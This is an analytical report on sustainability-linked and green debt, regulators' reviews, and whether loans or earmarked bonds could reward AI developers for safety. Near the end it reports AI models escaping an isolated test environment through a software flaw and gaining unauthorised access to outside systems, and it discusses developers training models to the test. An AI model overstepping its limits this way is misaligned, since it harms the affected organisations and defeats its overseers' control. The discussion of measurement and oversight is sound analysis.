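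The adjustment hardly affects some borrowers because they draw so little of their credit. Kim and colleagues found that companies with undisclosed terms had drawn only 9% of their credit lines before the loan, compared with 23% for similar companies, and did not draw more afterwards. With 9% of a $500 million facility drawn, a 5 bp increase would cost $22,500 a year.

Borrowers may also pay more for the label than they could save by meeting their targets. After counting all fees, Kim and colleagues estimated that sustainability-linked loans cost 8 to 18 bp more than comparable loans. A company that pays 8 bp extra for the chance of a 5 bp discount loses money even if it meets its targets every year. Kleymenova and colleagues, however, describe the loans as typically cheaper than conventional ones. If Kim and colleagues' estimate is right, these companies must want something other than the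 discount.

Publicity is one possible explanation, since missing a target can damage a company's reputation even if the step-up is small. The better results for bonds and for loans with disclosed terms fit this explanation, although companies choose how much to disclose. Stock prices support it less. Affolter et al. (2024) found that share prices rose when sustainability-linked bonds had KPIs beyond greenhouse gases, and inferred that investors had already taken emissions goals into account.

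The contract could also change how a company works internally. Once an emissions figure affects the interest rate, the finance department has to track it, an outside reviewer checks it and, in many loans, directors sign a certificate reporting it. A sustainability manager may then find it easier to get money for new boilers. This could happen even if the penalty is tiny, but none of these studies isolates this effect. It would be small for companies that had already set the target, audited the figure and reported it to the board.

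Selection explains more of the evidence than either of these. It explains the good scores before signing, the targets set in advance and the lack of any consistent improvement afterwards. It could also explain the decline among borrowers that kept their terms private, if companies that expected to do worse chose not to publish them. This doesn't rule out a modest effect on some companies, particularly bond issuers, but the studies don't give a solid estimate of its size.

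A sharper test would compare the emissions a contract covers with the same company's other emissions. For example, if a bond that covers a company's European factories but not its Asian ones works, emissions should fall faster in Europe after the sale. A general change in the company's attitude to climate would affect both regions, so the comparison would remove much of the selection problem. It could still mislead if the company had chosen to cover the factories it already planned to clean up.

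## How did regulators and the market respond to the criticism?

Regulators have largely left the industry to fix sustainability-linked debt itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote to banks twice, trade associations revised their principles several times, and the European Union has yet to decide whether to regulate the bonds. The rules on choosing and checking targets became stricter, but the loan principles still set no minimum penalty for missing them.

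### The Financial Conduct Authority's letters

Press criticism of weak loans grew from 2022. The FCA does not directly regulate these loans, but it questioned banks and other participants in March and April 2023. On June 29 it published the results in an open letter, *Review of the Sustainability-Linked Loans (SLL) Market* (2023).

One firm told the regulator that only 30% of 250 sustainability-linked loans completed in 2022 were "fit for purpose", and that half lacked robust KPIs. These figures reflect the firm's opinion, by its own standards, and are not a failure rate for the whole market.

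According to the FCA's letter, when an investment-grade borrower missed a target, its margin typically rose by about 2.5 basis points (bp), with a cap of around 5 bp. On a fully drawn $1 billion loan, 2.5 bp is $250,000 a year. Borrowers with lower credit ratings faced increases of 25 to 30 bp. The FCA had seen no growth in these amounts since the market began, even though interest rates had changed a great deal. If a company's total interest rate rises from 2% to 6%, a 2.5 bp penalty falls from 1.25% of its interest bill to about 0.4%.

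The FCA also found a conflict of interest. Banks typically counted these loans towards their sustainable finance goals, and some tied staff pay to those goals, so a banker could earn more by accepting an easy target. The FCA made no new rules, but it asked banks to consider its findings and hoped the industry's revised principles would help.

The FCA's second letter, *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), followed on August 14 and was more favourable. Loans now tended to have two or three targets that mattered to the business instead of a long, disconnected list. Some banks had refused to arrange loans with weak or irrelevant targets. The staff who negotiated a loan usually had no say in whether it counted towards the bank's goals.

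Banks had also begun to remove the sustainability label as a sanction, though rarely. The FCA took this as a sign of higher standards, although under common loan terms a borrower that loses the label also stops paying the higher margin. The penalties were still "de minimis", or too small to matter.

The FCA based this assessment on talks with banks and a sample of their lending procedures. It did not publish a count of loans or targets, so nobody can tell how much the 30% figure has improved.

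Alicia Kedzierski, a head of department at the FCA, added in a speech, *Raising standards in transition finance* (2025), that many borrowers had missed some of their targets and still chose a sustainability-linked structure when they refinanced. Kedzierski saw this as evidence that the loans were working well and that borrowers were holding themselves to ambitious targets. But a company that pays only 2.5 bp for missing a target has little to lose by taking out another sustainability-linked loan.

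### The loan principles, clause by clause

The LMA and its two sister associations revised their principles in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The table compares the last three versions. "Required" means the text uses "must" or "shall", and "recommended" means it uses "should" or similar wording.

| Clause | March 2022 | February 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI is material to the core business | Recommended | Required | Required |
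| KPI is consistent with the borrower's sustainability strategy | No separate rule | No separate rule | Required |
| An outsider can verify the KPI | No separate rule | No separate rule | Required where feasible |
| Target goes beyond business as usual | Recommended | Recommended | Required |
| Target goes beyond legal requirements | No rule | Recommended | Required |
| Each KPI has a target for every year | No rule | Recommended | Recommended |
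| Outside opinion before signing | Recommended where appropriate | Recommended where appropriate | Recommended where appropriate |
| Borrower reports to lenders at least yearly | Recommended where possible | Recommended | Required |
| Independent verification of results | Required every year | Required when the result could change the loan's terms | Required when the result could change the loan's terms |
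| Borrower reports publicly | Encouraged | Encouraged | Recommended, but private reporting is allowed |
| Minimum change in the interest rate | None | None | None |

The principles remain voluntary despite these requirements. A loan that breaks a requirement is still a valid contract, and Eco-Business notes that banks can call a loan sustainability-linked without strictly applying the principles.

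The firmer wording mainly helps outside reviewers, who had asked for it so they could judge whether a loan complied. Slaughter and May say most of the requirements added in 2025 already reflected normal practice. The American association had similarly described the 2023 changes as "modest (in substance)" (LSTA, 2023). The revisions may therefore have affected careless lenders more than careful ones.

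Some rules became looser. For a five-year loan with a single test in its final year, the 2022 version required an outsider to verify the borrower's performance every year, while the 2025 version requires verification only at the test. The borrower must still report every year, but lenders might have to rely on unverified figures until then.

The LMA guidance issued alongside the 2025 principles confirms that borrowers may go without annual targets if they have a strong reason. A company replacing a steelworks, for example, may make little measurable progress for several years and then a great deal at once. The guidance again allows ESG ratings as a KPI, after their removal in 2023 confused borrowers. It also allows companies to use the share of their investment that goes to green projects as a KPI, though it notes that more green spending does not guarantee lower emissions. In a later note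 to borrowers, the LMA describes some of the 2025 changes as "helpful flexibilities".

The 2025 guidance allows sleeping loans in "certain circumstances" instead of only in "exceptional instances". Even after the LMA tightened its model clauses in August 2026, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected some lenders to be wary of these loans, because lenders cannot fully assess a loan until its KPIs and targets are final.

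Under the 2025 principles, missing a target may now have a "structural" consequence instead of a higher margin, such as a drawstop, which prevents the borrower from drawing more money. For a company that depends on its credit line, that would be far more serious than a margin increase of 2.5 bp. Slaughter and May know of no British or European sustainability-linked loan with such a term.

### What changed for bonds

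ICMA revised its bond principles in June 2023 and again in June 2024, and the 2024 version remains current. According to Cuatrecasas' *Updates to the Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles and Illustrative KPIs Registry* (2024), under the 2024 version a KPI should be consistent with the issuer's strategy and reflect its most important issues. ICMA's list of example KPIs now distinguishes between core and secondary ones. An issuer can use a core KPI alone but should use secondary KPIs only in combinations equivalent to a core one.

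The 2024 version also addresses early repayment. An issuer that can call its bond should disclose when it may do so and the price it would pay if it had missed the target or not yet tested it. This disclosure helps investors spot a weak clause, but weak clauses are still allowed. Issuers should also explain what happens if they cannot calculate a KPI.

Some defenders of the market thought the criticism was misplaced. GlobalCapital argued in 2023 that these bonds were never meant to make companies change. In its view, the board has already set the targets, and the step-up is a small gift to investors if the company misses them. The size of the penalty would then hardly matter, since the bond mainly serves to draw investors' attention to the targets.

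That defence is coherent, but the industry itself describes the product as an incentive. The loan principles define a sustainability-linked loan as one that "incentivises a borrower" to achieve ambitious objectives, and LSTA says this definition mirrors the one for bonds. Critics who ask whether the incentive is large enough are therefore applying the market's own standard.

### Should the European Union regulate the bonds?

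The EU's Green Bond Regulation created an official label for green bonds, available to issuers since December 2024. It created no equivalent for sustainability-linked bonds, but Article 71(3) requires the European Commission to report by December 21, 2026 on whether these bonds need regulation, and to propose a law if appropriate. The report was still due when the Florence School of Banking and Finance published a brief on the question on November 16, and it appears not to have come out by early December.

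In the brief, de Witte finds the case for an official label "difficult to justify" under current conditions. The main argument for a label is that investors lack information about how demanding the targets are. An issuer with a hard target has no accepted way to show that its target is harder than others, so it may gain nothing from the extra ambition. De Witte thinks the market is unlikely to solve this problem on its own. An official label could help by setting a common standard.

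One argument against a label is that it cannot supply a carbon price, and the value of a climate commitment depends on one. The maximum penalty on the General Mills bond was worth $5.8 million in total, for missing an emissions cut of about 157,000 tonnes a year. AFME's *ESG Finance Report* shows that the EU carbon price had fallen to about €68 a tonne by mid-February 2026. If that price had applied to those emissions, the company would have paid more than €10 million every year.

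De Witte also points out that the fixed costs of a label would burden smaller issuers most, and that issuers who can make their commitments privately might switch to loans. The EU's other sustainable finance rules do not yet take account of sustainability-linked bonds.

Early use of the green label supports de Witte's caution. AFME, the European banks' trade body, counted 26 bonds that used it in 2025, which made up 7.8% of the EU's green bond sales by value. The same share of the EU's sustainability-linked bonds would have been about €1.1 billion, or roughly two large issues. Few issuers would probably use a sustainability-linked label at first, but it could influence others by showing what a demanding target looks like.

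De Witte expects the case for a label to strengthen if climate risks start to cost issuers more and carbon pricing covers more of the economy. The Commission could therefore say now what evidence would justify a label, especially evidence on whether it would change how issuers and investors behave, and at what cost. Some of that evidence will be hard to gather before a label exists, though the green label may offer clues.

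### How far has the market shrunk?

In the EU, yearly sales of sustainability-linked bonds have fallen by more than two-thirds since their peak in 2021. According to De Witte, they made up about 0.8% of the €1.8 trillion that EU issuers raised through bonds in 2025, compared with 15.8% for green bonds.

AFME's figures cover Europe, including the UK. They combine sustainability-linked bonds with transition bonds, which fund environmental improvements that do not qualify as "green". The LMA's loan figures are worldwide, so the table is better for comparing trends than market sizes.

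| Year | Sustainability-linked and transition bonds, Europe | Green bonds, Europe | Sustainability-linked loans, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €4 billion | €105 billion | $128 billion |
| 2020 | €6 billion | €132 billion | – |
| 2021 | €47 billion | €244 billion | $610 billion |
| 2022 | €40 billion | €263 billion | – |
| 2023 | €28 billion | €277 billion | about $392 billion |
| 2024 | €23 billion | €300 billion | $463 billion |
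| 2025 | €16 billion | €291 billion | – |

Loans have held up much better than bonds. Loan volume in 2024 was 24% below its peak, while European bond sales had halved. The remaining European bond market depends heavily on Italy, whose issuers accounted for 44% of the total in 2025.

The loan figures are less certain. Eco-Business reports that volumes more than halved in 2023, which contradicts the LMA's series. If the 2023 total was $392 billion, the 2022 total would have exceeded $780 billion, above the supposed peak of $610 billion. The two sources must be using different data or definitions.

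The LMA also reports that lending to "small and medium-sized enterprises" grew from about $25 billion in 2020 to $63 billion in 2024. But the 2024 figure covers 119 deals averaging about $530 million each, so these borrowers are larger than the small businesses that, according to the FCA, cannot afford the reporting and outside checks.

### Why did bond sales fall?

A general rise in interest rates is not enough to explain why sales of sustainability-linked bonds did worse than sales of green bonds. Higher rates discourage companies from issuing either kind, yet European green bond sales rose by 23% between 2021 and 2024. Rates might have reduced sales of sustainability-linked bonds more if more of their issuers had weak credit ratings, but the sales totals don't separate issuers by rating, so they can't confirm this.

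The same comparison weakens the argument that a political backlash against ESG caused the decline. Such a backlash should affect green bonds too, but their European sales fell by only 3% in 2025, while sales of sustainability-linked and transition bonds fell by 30%. Politics may explain more of the decline in the United States, where the backlash has been strongest.

Stricter standards cannot have started the decline, because European bond sales fell by 15% in 2022, before ICMA's 2023 revision and the FCA's first letter. Stricter standards may have contributed later, and the FCA accepts that they could reduce loan volumes in the near term by filtering out poor deals. But worldwide loan volumes grew by 18% in 2024, so any such effect was too small to prevent growth that year.

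The lack of a price benefit is a more convincing explanation. Bankers told GlobalCapital in 2023 that sustainability-linked bonds rarely priced better than an issuer's ordinary debt, whereas green bonds sometimes did. Feldhütter and colleagues estimated a label premium of about 1.2 bp, which could easily save an issuer less than it spends on outside reviews and staff time. Companies may have rushed into the market in 2021 expecting a larger saving and left when they did not get it.

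Companies may also have feared bad publicity. The FCA heard that borrowers worried about the scrutiny that follows a missed target. This is consistent with loans doing better than bonds, since loan targets are often private. However, the best-known misses came after bond sales had begun to fall, so at first companies probably feared being accused of greenwashing over easy targets. Banks also had an incentive to keep promoting the loans, since many counted them towards their sustainable finance goals.

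GlobalCapital suggests that EU disclosure rules are another cause. The rules require most asset managers to show how they meet sustainable investment objectives. If green bonds count towards those objectives and sustainability-linked bonds do not, fund managers will prefer green bonds, even if sustainability-linked bonds would do more to improve a company's behaviour.

The sales figures cannot distinguish between these last three explanations, because each predicts that sales of sustainability-linked bonds will fall relative to green bonds. GlobalCapital's review of Europe's 50 biggest issuers in spring 2023 found only five that had clearly passed up a chance to sell another sustainability-linked bond by choosing a green or conventional one. The early decline may therefore have been due more to a shortage of new issuers than to established ones leaving.

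A better test would track how companies raised money after they stopped issuing sustainability-linked bonds. A move to green bonds would suggest that investor demand or disclosure rules mattered most, while a move to sustainability-linked loans would suggest that the companies feared publicity. If most went back to ordinary bonds, the most likely reason would be that the label had not saved them enough money.

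## Would money earmarked for safety work better than a rate tied to safety results?

A lender that doubts it can measure an AI developer's safety could instead specify what the developer spends the money on. Green bonds, the main type of use-of-proceeds bond, work this way for environmental projects.

### How a green bond works

The issuer lists the kinds of project that qualify, tracks the money and publishes reports on where it went. Apple, for example, sold a $1 billion green bond in 2017 to pay for renewable energy and energy efficiency at its sites and in its supply chain.

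*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) reports that about two-thirds of the 1,189 corporate green bonds sold from 2013 to 2018 had outside certification. Under the Climate Bonds Initiative's standard, a certifier checks before the sale that the projects are eligible and that the company can track the money. After the sale, it checks that the money went to those projects.

A company that breaks these rules must tell the initiative's board within a month of finding out. If it doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the board withdraws the certificate, but the interest rate normally stays the same.

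Repsol, which later paid a step-up on its sustainability-linked bond, also issued a €500 million green bond. In May 2017, critics judged the green bond noncompliant, and the main green bond indices dropped it. Flammer notes that Repsol's share price fell by about 1% on the day of the controversy, but shares often move that much for no particular reason.

| | Green bond | Sustainability-linked bond |
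|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | To spend the money on eligible projects | To reach a target by a set date |
| What an outsider checks | Which projects qualify and where the money went | The KPI result |
| If the projects go ahead but emissions don't fall | No breach | Higher interest if the company misses an emissions target |
| What a broken promise or missed target costs | The certificate and some reputation | Usually 25 bp and some reputation |

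### Why the money may change nothing

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. An AI developer might plan to spend $200 million of its own cash on safety next year and $800 million on data centres. It could then borrow another $200 million through either an ordinary bond or a "safety bond" whose proceeds must go to safety work.

| Borrowing | Safety spending | Data centre spending |
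|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $800 million |
| Ordinary bond | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Safety bond | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Safety bond that must add to planned spending | $400 million | $800 million |

In the third row, the developer spends the bond money on safety work it had already planned and uses the cash this frees for data centres. Its allocation report could truthfully show that every borrowed dollar went to safety, even though the bond did not increase safety spending.

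An earmark has an effect only if the bond is larger than what the developer had already planned to spend on safety. If it had planned to spend $50 million, a $200 million safety bond would force it to spend at least $150 million more.

Green bonds seem to fund few new green projects. In *Green Bonds*, Lam and Wurgler (2024) found that only 2% of the proceeds of American corporate and municipal green bonds started projects with clearly novel green features. About 30% of the corporate money and 45% of the municipal money refinanced ordinary debt, according to the NZ Herald. Investors did not pay more for bonds that funded something new.

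The 2% figure comes from a strict test that counted only projects that were novel for the issuer. A utility building its tenth wind farm would fail, even if it replaced a coal plant. BNN Bloomberg's *Green Bonds Aren’t Driving New Climate Action in US, Study Says* (2024) quotes Ulf Erlandsson of AFII, who called it "misguided" to denigrate the market for financing existing green projects. Refinancing could lead companies to build more wind farms if it made them cheaper to own. But Flammer compared green bonds with similar ordinary bonds from the same issuers and found a median difference in yield of exactly zero. Some other studies reviewed by Berrada and colleagues find a small discount.

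A University of Washington thesis by Mao is more favourable to green bonds. It found that companies did not pay the proceeds out to shareholders, and were less likely to roll over debt with them than with the proceeds of conventional bonds. This suggests that companies respect the earmark, but they could still have paid shareholders with other cash that the bonds freed up.

### Do emissions fall after a company sells a green bond?

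Flammer matched companies that sold green bonds with similar companies in the same country and industry that sold ordinary bonds in the same year. The green issuers' carbon dioxide emissions then fell and their environmental ratings rose. Flammer (2020) found in a companion paper, *Green Bonds*, that these improvements were significant only for certified bonds.

Flammer does not claim that the bonds caused the improvement. The average bond raised $260 million, while the average issuer had $33.5 billion in assets, so the bonds were probably too small to change company-wide emissions. Her explanation is that companies already committed to improving issue green bonds to signal that commitment to investors. Share prices rose by about 0.5% around the announcements, and by more for certified bonds and first-time issuers.

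Later evidence conflicts. *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026) calls the findings mixed and cites a 2025 study by Aswani and Rajgopal that found no evidence that companies cut emissions after selling green bonds. *Green versus Conventional Corporate Debt* (2025), by Cortina Lorente, Raddatz and colleagues, reports that carbon intensity fell by up to 50% after companies issued green debt. These studies face the same selection problem as studies of sustainability-linked debt.

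A safety bond would be a weak signal of commitment, because any AI developer with a $200 million safety budget could issue a bond that size at little extra cost beyond certification and paperwork. The bond would show that the developer had a safety budget, but not whether it would protect that budget if a competitor pulled ahead.

### When does an earmark beat a price on results?

*The Optimal Design of Green Securities* (Barbalau and Zeni, 2021) models a company choosing between the two kinds of debt. The company can take on a green project that costs extra and earns no more than its ordinary business, but brings an environmental benefit of uncertain size. Investors value this benefit as much as money. The company learns the size of the benefit before investors do and may be able to exaggerate it.

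A company that issues a green bond must commit to a project before it knows how well the project will work, and someone must pay to check that commitment. Sustainability-linked debt lets the company wait until it knows more before committing to a project.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, the project costs $10 million, and its benefit is equally likely to be worth $24 million or $4 million. Checking the commitment costs $1 million.

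- **Green bond:** the average benefit is $14 million, which leaves $3 million after the two costs.
- **Sustainability-linked debt:** the company goes ahead only if the benefit turns out to be $24 million. It gains $14 million half the time, or $7 million on average.

The sustainability-linked debt is worth $4 million more than the green bond if the company cannot exaggerate its results. If it can, investors will expect inflated figures and charge a higher interest rate from the start. If the higher rate costs the company more than $4 million, the green bond is the better choice.

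*The Optimal Design of Green Debt* (Barbalau, 2025) presents a later version of the model that adds a third option, a contract combining an earmark with debt tied to results. This contract is best when manipulation is possible at some cost. Debt tied to results alone is best when manipulation is impossible, and an earmark alone is best when manipulation costs nothing.

The 2021 paper also predicts that when investors cannot tell which companies are honest, the best companies will choose green bonds as an expensive proof of commitment. Consistent with this, Barbalau and Zeni found that issuers of sustainability-linked debt had lower credit ratings and higher emissions relative to their assets than green bond issuers. But heavy emitters may simply have too few green projects to spend a green bond's proceeds on.

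AI safety results can probably be manipulated at some cost, because developers run many of the tests themselves but outsiders can repeat some of them. Under the model, a combined contract would therefore be preferable.

However, two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. First, it assumes that the green project loses money unless investors reward it, so the company would not otherwise fund it and fungibility cannot arise. AI developers already pay for a good deal of safety work, so earmarked money could replace their own spending. Second, it assumes that investors can verify the company's costly action if they pay for a check. An auditor can confirm that a developer spent $10 million on an experiment, but may struggle to determine whether the experiment was safety research.

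### What could a safety bond pay for?

Outside audits are the easiest safety work to earmark money for, because the invoices would be simple to check and a developer could not easily use an audit to make its models more capable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. A bond could fund similar work at other developers.

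Other kinds of safety work are harder to separate from the rest of the business:

| Use of the money | What an auditor could check | Why it might not add much safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | Staff, computing time and test reports | The developer may need them before a release anyway |
| Security for model weights | Equipment, staff and trial break-ins | The weights are valuable, so the developer already has reason to guard them |
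| Interpretability (research into how models work internally) | Staff and computing time | The findings may also help build better models |
| Monitoring of AI systems at work | Computing time | The developer may need it to run the systems at all |

Monitoring also shows the weakness of judging safety by spending. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If engineers found a way to catch the same problems at an added cost of 10%, the company would be just as safe but would appear to have halved its effort. A bond that rewarded spending would discourage this improvement.

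Some safety research directly makes models more capable. OpenAI's alignment work included training models with human feedback and training AI systems to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Human feedback also makes chatbots more useful to customers, and a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research. The work can still improve safety, but a developer could use a loosely worded safety bond to fund much of its ordinary product development.

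### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of this kind was for computing power, which AI researchers often find harder to get than money. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders resigned. According to six sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), the team never received anything close to 20%, and executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders 2024).

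One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators later asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI said it would honour the pledge. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for safety work "across the entire company", NDTV reports. The original announcement had said that many teams would contribute, which gives some basis for counting work outside the Superalignment team. But Altman left out the words "secured to date", which matter a great deal for a company growing this fast.

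OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The table uses the 2023 figure as a rough estimate of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Meaning of the pledge | Capacity for safety in 2025 | Share of all capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of 2023 capacity each year | 0.01 GW | 0.5% |
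| 20% of 2023 capacity each year | 0.04 GW | 2% |
| 20% of current capacity each year | 0.38 GW | 20% |

The largest figure is 38 times the smallest. OpenAI expected more than $20 billion in revenue in 2025, or over $10 billion per gigawatt. At that average, the broadest version of the pledge would tie up capacity that generates about $4 billion of revenue a year, compared with about $100 million for the narrowest. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to prefer a narrow version.

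The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI appears not to have published how much of the promised computing power it has used. A bond contract could have specified the total, the yearly amounts and which work counted, and required an audited allocation report. The team's shortfall would then have been visible within a year, but under ordinary green bond terms it would not have raised OpenAI's interest rate.

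### Combining additional spending with a price on results

A combined contract would require the developer to spend more on safety than it otherwise would, and would tie its interest rate to safety results. Kölbel and Lambillon note that some bonds are already both green and sustainability-linked. The green label alone, however, does not require additional spending.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a tax credit with a version of the spending requirement. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would let developers claim 25% of qualifying safety and security investments if they spent more than in the previous year. They would also have to publish their findings, with exceptions for security, and maintain a public safety policy.

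Last year's spending is a poor baseline for a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer spends 4% of a $5 billion research budget, or $200 million, on safety. If that budget doubles, keeping the same share would raise safety spending to $400 million. A $200 million safety bond could pay for that whole increase and still appear to fund additional work. A better baseline would be 4% of the new budget, so the developer would have to spend $600 million in total, including the bond money. An auditor could average the share over several earlier years to keep the developer from lowering its baseline by cutting safety spending just before the sale.

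A normal step-up would be far too small to enforce this. On a $200 million bond, a 25 bp step-up would cost the developer $500,000 a year, while skipping the additional work would save it $200 million. The contract could instead require the money to be held in a separate account and released only after an auditor confirmed spending above the baseline. A developer that refused to do the work would then pay interest on money it could not use.

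The results clause could apply to the developer's other debt, where more interest is at stake. A 25 bp increase on $10 billion of borrowing would cost $25 million a year. If the developer spent the bond money on product work relabelled as safety, its safety results would be less likely to improve and it might have to pay the higher rate. If it inflated its results, it would still have had to fund the additional safety work.

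Persuading a developer to sign would be difficult. An ordinary safety bond lets it borrow for work it had already planned, but this one would make it repay $200 million, with interest, for work it had not intended to do. A 25% tax credit would cover only $50 million of that. Most developers would probably refuse unless investors accepted a much lower interest rate, and a developer that signed without such a discount would send an expensive signal of commitment.

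## What could a safety-linked loan measure?

To tie an AI developer's interest rate to its safety results, the lender and developer need a measure that both will accept when money depends on it. The first four tests below are based on the LMA principles' requirements for KPIs. The fifth is based on the ways borrowers have improved their sustainability figures without changing much else.

1. Relevance: does the measure track the chance of serious harm?
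2. Counting: would two people who followed the definition get the same number?
3. Verification: can an outsider check the number without taking the developer's word for it?
4. Comparison: do past results or other developers' results show what a demanding target would be?
5. Influence: can the developer improve the number by becoming safer, and is there no cheaper way to improve it?

This table gives a rough judgement of eight candidates.

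| Measure | Relevance | Counting | Verification | Comparison | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations published by the day of release | Indirect | Easy | Easy | Good | Fair, but a thin report also counts |
| Safety framework deadlines met | Indirect | Easy | Easy | Poor | Poor, because the developer can move the deadlines |
| Audit findings fixed on time | Good | Easy | Easy | None yet | Fair, but depends on a strict auditor |
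| Incidents reported within a set period | Indirect | Fair | Hard | Poor | Fair, but not looking for incidents also works |
| Security standard reached | Good | Easy | Easy | Good | Good, if the standard covers the right systems |
| Safety's share of spending or computing | Weak | Hard | Hard | Poor | Poor, because the developer can relabel other work |
| Score in a standard misbehaviour test | Closest to the risk | Easy | Fair | Unstable | Poor, because the developer can train for the test |
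| Outside rating | Mixed | Easy | Easy | Fair | Fair, but publishing more also helps |

None of the candidate measures meets every criterion. Publication dates, deadlines, audit findings and security certificates are procedural measures. They show whether the developer did what it promised, and an outsider can usually check them from documents. Outcome measures, which are test scores and incident counts, show how the models behaved. They reflect the risk more directly but are easier to distort, and test scores go out of date quickly.

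### What procedural measures would reward

The simplest target is publishing a model's evaluations by the day it is released. Anthropic published evaluations of new models at least four times between June and November 2026, so a lender could check its record in an afternoon. But evaluations published on time can still contain errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and needed corrections two days later, including to figures that named the wrong model.

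A developer can also meet a publication target by publishing bad results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that when the model worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. That report would still have earned the full discount. This is acceptable if the aim is openness, because a developer that had to pay more interest after reporting bad results would have a reason to leave them out.

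This target would be business as usual for Anthropic, so it wouldn't count as ambitious under the loan principles. Other developers would have to do more to meet it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, six of the nine companies got a D+ or lower for sharing information.

The release date may also be the wrong deadline, since a developer can use a powerful model internally for weeks before customers get it. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by September 23, more than six weeks before Anthropic released the model. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. A loan could set the same deadline, although an outsider would need access to internal records to check whether the developer met it.

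Deadlines in a developer's own safety framework are harder to use because the developer can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates research and for biological and chemical weapons, and different rules on the dates that risk reports cover. Some of these changes may be improvements, but if a loan measured compliance with the current framework, a developer could weaken the framework and still comply fully. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The loan agreement would therefore have to attach the framework as it stood on the day of signing.

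Even a fixed framework leaves room for argument if its thresholds are vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions, but wants to know which number would have triggered the next level of safeguards.

Such vagueness could be expensive if a loan were tied to the speed of AI research. In the Opus 5.5 report, Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its pace of development, caused by AI, as one sign that a model has become much more dangerous. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. If that decision had determined a 25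 bp step-up on $10 billion of debt, Anthropic's interest bill would have changed by $25 million a year depending on whether an estimate of 1.9, with a wide margin of error, counted as 2.

### Audit findings and security standards

A measure based on audit findings would avoid some of these problems. An auditor would examine the developer, list the weaknesses it found, grade each by severity and set a deadline for fixing it. The KPI would be the share of serious weaknesses that the developer fixed by its deadline, as confirmed by the auditor. If the auditor found 12 serious weaknesses and the developer fixed 10 on time, the score would be 83%.

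The share of findings fixed on time is a better measure than the number of findings. If a developer paid less interest for having few findings, it would look for an auditor that found little. Even with the share, a lenient auditor can help the developer by grading weaknesses as minor or setting distant deadlines, so the lenders would need a say in choosing the auditor.

No AI developer appears to publish a list of audit findings with the dates it fixed them. If the first audits finished in 2027, the three-year record that the loan principles recommend would not be complete until 2029.

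Security is the procedural measure with the longest history, because companies in many industries already hold certificates for standards such as ISO 27001. But that standard covers general information security management, and a certificate does not establish that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A lender would learn more by hiring hackers to try to steal the weights. It would need to keep the results confidential, since a published list of weaknesses would help real attackers.

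The security target would also have to cover threats from inside. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how several OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A certificate covering only defenses against outside hackers would not have measured this risk.

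### Why paying for fewer incidents would reward concealment

The number of serious incidents seems an obvious thing to measure, since a safer developer should have fewer. But lenders can count only the incidents that someone finds and reports. Suppose a $10 billion loan has a margin that falls by 5 bp if the developer reports five incidents or fewer in a year, and rises by 5 bp if it reports more. Two invented developers could get these results:

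| | Actual incidents | Share the developer finds | Reported incidents | Change in yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that searches thoroughly | 6 | 100% | 6 | $5 million more |
| Developer that barely searches | 12 | 25% | 3 | $5 million less |

The second developer has twice as many incidents and pays $10 million less. The first developer would have saved $10 million, without lying to anyone, if it had stopped searching after finding the fifth incident.

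The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic voluntarily searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own past cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

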